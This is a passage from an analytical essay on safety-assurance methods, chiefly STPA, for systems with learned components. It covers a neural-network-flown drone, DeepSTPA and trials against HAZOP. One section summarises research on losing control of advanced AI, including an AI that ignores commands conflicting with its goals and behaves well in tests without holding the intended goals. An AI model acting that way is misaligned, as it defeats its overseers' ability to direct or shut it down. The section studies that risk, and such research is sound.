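With partial credit, 3,000 successful tests of the component and 3,000 of the guard can replace 3 million tests only if the guard is tested on cases in which the component has made an error. At one error per 1,000 demands, it takes about 3 million demands to collect those cases. Testers can build difficult cases instead, but then they have to show that these resemble the errors that will occur in service. Or they can test the guard on ordinary cases and assume that it does equally well when the component has made an error, which is the independence assumption that Leveson distrusts.

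Another problem is that some guards need machine learning themselves. For example, a guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles usually needs it to locate them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some credit for learned components is unavoidable in such systems. They suggest limiting it by using several different kinds of sensor and model, and by dividing the operating conditions into small, well-defined sets.

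They agree with Leveson that many disasters come from interactions between parts that work correctly, and they name STPA among the methods for finding such problems. Unlike her, they concentrate on component failure, because they consider current AI unreliable enough to cause a lot of it, and they state their targets as failure rates. A guard that enforces a limit on speed or distance fits her theory well, since the limit is a safety constraint. She would probably be more sceptical of a second network that duplicates the first.

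McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues at York are more willing to give credit. In *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), they hold that existing safety processes remain sound but need additions. Their SACE procedure covers the whole autonomous system, starting with where and how it will operate, and their AMLAS procedure covers each learned component. In AMLAS, developers derive the component's requirements from the system's hazards, justify the training data, train the model, test it on data kept out of development, and check it again on the actual hardware. At every stage they add to a safety case in GSN.

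This is closer to Leveson's thinking than the use of GSN suggests. McDermid and colleagues stress that safety depends on context, so the same humanoid robot presents different hazards in a factory and a retirement home. They also look separately for errors in the system's picture of the world and for decisions that would be dangerous even if that picture were perfect. Leveson makes nearly the same distinction between a process model and a control algorithm.

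So far people have used AMLAS, the component procedure, more widely than SACE. Applications include wildfire detection from satellites and a pedestrian emergency braking system, the latter by a team that did not help develop the method. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs. This is a large omission, because a developer can complete every stage and still not know whether the evidence justifies the credit claimed for the component.

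The National Academies committee found in 2025 that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. Training tends to trade accuracy on rare cases, which may be the dangerous ones, for accuracy on common cases. The committee thinks developers could close the gap by verifying a set level of accuracy across all the conditions in which the system has to work, using test data collected by a separate team. A component redesigned in this way might earn substantial credit, so the committee does not reject learned components in principle. It also weighs the accuracy target against the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the system, which is a systems argument of the kind Leveson makes.

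The same National Academies committee calls for new standards, regulations and test methods. It also wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it goes into wide use, whereas now safety is often investigated after an accident. Leveson would agree about the timing, but she has the least trust in evidence from a demonstration at the end of development.

Some people in aviation see less need for change. Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), reported that panellists at the institute's aviation forum in Las Vegas listed two ideas as myths: that AI systems are not safe, and that certifying aircraft with AI would take an entirely new set of assurance methods. Kim Wasson of the aircraft maker Joby said that people declare systems safe based on "the ability to demonstrate processes". Leveson and Thomas reject that standard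 for software when it means only that developers followed a rigorous procedure. Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace said that the main danger was unintended behaviour and that addressing it required larger sets of validation data. More data would help with errors that testers can sample, but not with flawed requirements.

Three of the four panellists worked for companies in the industry, and the moderator's company was developing AI for aircraft that it hoped to certify, so they had a commercial interest in the answer. Their view is also narrower than it first appears, because they considered it another myth that AI will directly control the aircraft. If the AI only advises a pilot or a conventional flight computer that can reject a bad suggestion, the safety case relies on it much less, and Bloomfield and Rushby might approve the same design.

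## Hazard analyses of AI systems and tests of the method

In a July 2023 test, the US Air Force flew a large drone, the XQ-58A, under the direct control of a neural network. Bowers and Thomas (2024) describe the hazard analysis done before the flight in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*. Ryan Bowers worked for the test squadron and Thomas is Leveson's regular co-author, so the paper is a good example of how people close to her analyze a learned controller.

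### An aircraft flown by a neural network

The software agent learned to fly in simulation through reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error that rewards good results. It received data on the drone's state, safety limits and surrounding objects. It commanded the roll rate, the throttle and the load factor, which is how hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes over. Separate projects had developed the drone and the agent before anyone combined them.

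The drone's flight computer clipped extreme commands and disabled the agent if the aircraft exceeded set limits of speed or altitude. The agent had a similar cut-off of its own, and its training had rewarded it for staying within the limits. The remote pilot could also disable it at any time. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, Bowers and Thomas gave the agent no credit. They assumed the network "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards were sufficient, without trying to predict what it would do.

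A test conductor is at the top of their control structure and talks to a remote pilot, an autonomy operator and the pilot of a crewed aircraft flying nearby. The remote pilot can fly the drone by hand or switch its autonomy mode on and off. The agent sends its commands to the flight computer, which moves the control surfaces. The flight computer also runs a scripted manoeuvre that levels the drone before returning control to the remote pilot.

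The slides explain unsafe control actions with a teaching example about a different drone, the X-47B, which lands on aircraft carriers. In the example, the software aborts a landing when there is too little fuel for another attempt. It has no measurement of the crosswind at the landing site, so it incorrectly infers it from the aircraft's sideways drift at altitude. The operator has heard from the ground that the crosswind is acceptable, expects the drone to land, and therefore does not order it to. Both decisions make sense given each controller's own process model, but together they could cause the loss of the aircraft.

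For the XQ-58A itself, the first problem was that the command limiters checked each command separately. They would accept a hard roll and a hard pull together even if only one of them was safe at that moment. They also kept no record of earlier commands, so the agent could have rocked the aircraft back and forth in growing swings while each command stayed within bounds. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism that would block unsafe manoeuvres.

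The second problem was that testers could not easily change the limits at which the flight computer disabled the agent. To check that this cut-off worked, they would have had to fly the drone to its real limits. With adjustable limits, they could set a false floor at a safe height and fly below that instead. The recommendations were to make the limits adjustable and involve testers earlier in the design.

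The third was that the remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The display could report "autonomy mode" when the agent was not in control, so a pilot might wrongly think the agent was flying and withhold a command the aircraft needed. MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, which carries the abstract of the original 2023 paper, calls such scenarios potentially catastrophic. It adds a fourth finding, that the scripted manoeuvre for returning control to the pilot introduced its own risks.

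All of these problems are outside the neural network. A conventional program in the agent's place would have exposed the same gaps, although engineers could have read its code to see which commands it might give. The case therefore supports Leveson's emphasis on the whole system, but it provides little evidence about whether STPA can find faults in a learned component.

The team did its analysis after the usual airworthiness and safety assessments, so the findings were new to the project. By then the design was fixed, so some remedies had to be test procedures, which Bowers and Thomas found heavy-handed. They recommend doing STPA during design. The study shows that analysts can find credible scenarios around a learned controller, but it followed only one test programme, with nothing to compare it with, so it cannot show whether accidents become rarer.

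Hobbs (2022) and six co-authors had already applied STPA to a similar arrangement, in which a neural network flies an uncrewed wingman in formation and a separate system prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. Here too, the analysis helped to design the separate system, whose safety constraints they derived with STPA.

### Leveson's paper on camera-guided landing

Leveson co-authored the January 2025 paper on drones that take off and land vertically. According to MIT's summary, the team combined camera data with other sensor data, drew a control structure that included the vision system and the flight controller, and proposed ways to prevent the unsafe control actions they found. They expect the design to make landings more reliable, but the summary reports no measured improvement.

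The vision system is probably not a learned component. It looks for AprilTags, which are printed black-and-white squares similar to simple barcodes. Ordinary code can find a tag by searching for a four-sided outline and reading the pattern inside, and the summary does not mention machine learning. The designers also know exactly what a tag looks like, so they do not have to specify the system's behaviour through data. The paper shows how to include a camera in an STPA, but it does not address the harder case of a learned vision system.

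### How far inside the model to look

Some researchers think treating the model as a black box leaves out too much. Senczyszyn (2025) states in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* that STPA is not sufficient for reinforcement learning. Senczyszyn's version, RL-STPA, divides what the agent has learned into subtasks and tests it under deliberate disturbances to expose loss scenarios and measure failure rates. Senczyszyn demonstrates the method on a drone that navigates by itself.

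Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, examine the inside of such systems in more detail. They first surveyed 144 papers and kept the 31 that actually combined STPA with learning systems. Self-driving road vehicles were the most common subject. In 17 of the 31 papers, researchers had modified STPA or combined it with another method. Only two papers modelled the system's development as well as its operation, and none analysed anything smaller than a whole component.

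Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA to fill those gaps. It mainly changes the second step, drawing the control structure. The diagram now includes the developers who prepare, train and test the model, and the layers of the neural network. In the third step, DeepSTPA adds some subtypes of unsafe control action, such as "incomplete" and "perturbed". The paper's example is an emergency braking system that uses reinforcement learning. One unsafe control action is a developer's incomplete reward function, which might leave out a secondary goal. Another occurs inside the network, which scores each possible action by its predicted future reward and picks the one with the highest score. If the predictions are wrong, the network may pick the wrong action.

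The authors rated DeepSTPA "comprehensive" at identifying hazards and causes and ordinary STPA only "partial", though they also rated their own method as more costly and difficult. The comparison is weak because they judged it themselves and took the ordinary STPA from other researchers' analysis of a basic braking system. A bigger diagram was bound to produce more entries, and they call the result unsurprising. Adding developers is useful but not very new, since Leveson's control structures already include manufacturers and regulators. The layer-by-layer analysis is more original, but it leads to requirements such as using more varied training data. That is sensible advice for almost any model, but it gives engineers no clear test that a particular car must pass.

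Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, analyze the wider system around a model rather than the model's internals. They tried STPA on three systems: a regression model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. Their access varied a lot. They relied mainly on one meeting and a published paper for the sepsis model, while for the insulin system the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months.

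In the first step, they count losses such as privacy and creativity alongside death and injury, and include both development and use within the system's boundaries. In the second, they allow a component to change roles. A sepsis alert is advice if doctors may ignore it, but a controller if the hospital requires them to act on it. The third step needed little change. In the fourth, they add scenarios in which retraining or new uses change what a system does before anyone updates its safeguards. Leveson has the same worry about conventional systems, but a learned component may change more often.

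One hazard they identify is that a doctor misdiagnoses a baby after misreading an alert. An audit of the model's accuracy could miss this, because the model might perform acceptably while the doctor trusts it too much. The example supports Leveson's argument about components, but the researchers did not compare their version of STPA with the ordinary one or with any other method. They also acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' values and choices, and suggest having several analysts cross-check each other's lists.

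### Losing control of AI

Some AI researchers fear that people will lose the ability to direct advanced AI or shut it down. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, treat this as a failure of the kind that Leveson's theory describes. People are the controllers, and the AI is part of the process they are trying to control. The authors sort possible causes by where in the loop they arise:

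| Part of the loop | Examples of what could go wrong |
|---|---|
| How people choose their actions | Regulation lags behind the technology, or an organisation depends on the AI too much to switch it off |
| People's process model | They misjudge the AI's abilities, or take good behaviour in tests as proof that it has the intended goals |
| The process that contains the AI | The AI does not carry out a command that conflicts with its goals |
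| Actuators, sensors and delays | A command arrives late, or feedback is missing or false |

The third row also covers an AI that might disregard a command because carrying it out would create a hazard, so disobedience is not always unsafe. The categories also overlap. The authors discuss an AI with unintended goals under the controlled process, but one of their tables lists the same scenario as a failure of the controller's process model. This overlap makes the scheme more useful as a set of prompts than as a way to decide who should fix a problem.

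Barrett and colleagues tried the scheme on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chat messages for bomb threats, and reported that it was straightforward to apply. This is a modest test because the people who wrote the scheme's prompts also used them. The scheme covers a human controller and an AI already in operation, but not interactions between several AI agents, AI that changes its own training, or people who deliberately undermine control. Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether the scheme would work for AI more capable than people.

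### Trials against older methods

A worked analysis does not show what another method would have found on the same system. In 2022 Thomas and three co-authors presented a comparison with HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a standard method in the chemical industry. A HAZOP team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, a flow were too high or went backwards. Two expert teams analysed the same real system, one with each method. The system's flaws had already caused a costly incident, which neither team knew about.

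According to MIT's summary, the STPA team identified hazardous behaviour by people and automation that the HAZOP team missed, and made critical recommendations that the HAZOP team did not make and that would have prevented the incident. This comparison is better evidence than a textbook exercise about Warsaw, because the analysts could not work backwards from a known accident. The result also fits Leveson's argument in her 2026 paper that HAZOP's assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete.

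Only one team used each method, however, so the result could be due to a stronger team rather than a stronger method. The choice of system also matters, because a plant whose known flaws involve operators and automation suits STPA. HAZOP might have done better on a plant with a corroding pipe. A full comparison would also count the flaws that HAZOP found and STPA missed.

The aviation authorities' evaluation involved more people but was less controlled. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes the project, which the FAA sponsored, with Van Houdt as one of the sponsors. About 20 FAA specialists and experts from the European and Brazilian regulators, the UN's aviation agency and NASA learned STPA in workshops and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed by standard methods. The organisers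 then compared both sets of results with problems found in service that neither group had known about.

Participants found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked. On each question in the final survey, including whether safety assessments should incorporate STPA, more than two-thirds of respondents agreed. Most also believed that STPA would catch the Boeing 737 MAX's automation and human factors problems more reliably than current practice, but they already knew what those problems were.

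The flaws they found are stronger evidence for the method than their opinions, which they gave after a course on it. But a fresh team may find new flaws whatever method it uses, and no second group spent the same time reviewing the systems again with the standard methods. Thomas and Van Houdt also note that the project did not cover a full certification, and that STPA teams typically need a facilitator with years of experience on large projects. The FAA does not yet have detailed criteria for reviewing an STPA, and publishing SAE J3307 does not by itself provide them.

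In a 2021 project at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, staff who learned STPA also found real flaws in instrumentation and control systems that teams using traditional methods had missed. Thomas was the first author of the project's report too.

Thomas and Van Houdt's appendix describes a case that comes closer to a prediction. In 2014 Rolls-Royce published an STPA of an aircraft engine controller that had already passed its reviews and flown for two years. The analysis found a potentially catastrophic scenario with a single common cause, along with 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. Regulators later approved controllers with the same intended functions for other aircraft, without an STPA. On two occasions, such a controller shut down both engines. Thomas and Van Houdt say that both shutdowns happened as the STPA had predicted, and that the changes made after the second one matched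 its recommendations.

An analysis published before an accident is much harder to tailor to that accident than one written later. But Thomas matched the events to the analysis after the accident, and a list of more than 30 causes gave him many chances to find a match. The case also comes from a selection of STPA's uses, so it does not show how often an STPA misses the accident that eventually happens.

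Leveson claims more broadly in her 2024 slides that hundreds of evaluations and comparisons with traditional methods, some of them controlled studies and others in industry, "all show STPA is better" at finding critical requirements or design flaws. The HAZOP comparison and the two regulators' projects are consistent with this, but Thomas is an author of all three. He did not run hundreds of studies, so his involvement cannot explain her whole claim, but a unanimous record may partly reflect which results people publish and what they count. A method that lists worst cases and removes none will tend to do well if the measure is the number of scenarios.

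Leveson also says that every study that measured resources found STPA needed orders of magnitude fewer. This is harder to believe, because the sessions on the XQ-58A took 11 days, including training, and a hundredfold saving would mean that a conventional assessment of the same scope would occupy the same team for 1,100 days. Some saving is plausible, since the aviation specialists complained that existing methods are burdensome. The 15–20 per cent return on investment mentioned in her slides is one defence contractor's claim.

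These trials tested STPA on conventional systems, so their results apply most directly to work like the XQ-58A study, where the problems were in limiters, displays and procedures. The results apply less well to faults inside a learned component. Engineers could write down the requirements missing from the engine controller and add them. An STPA team studying a pedestrian detector might well predict that it will miss people in fog, but someone would still have to find out how thick the fog must be and which people the detector misses.
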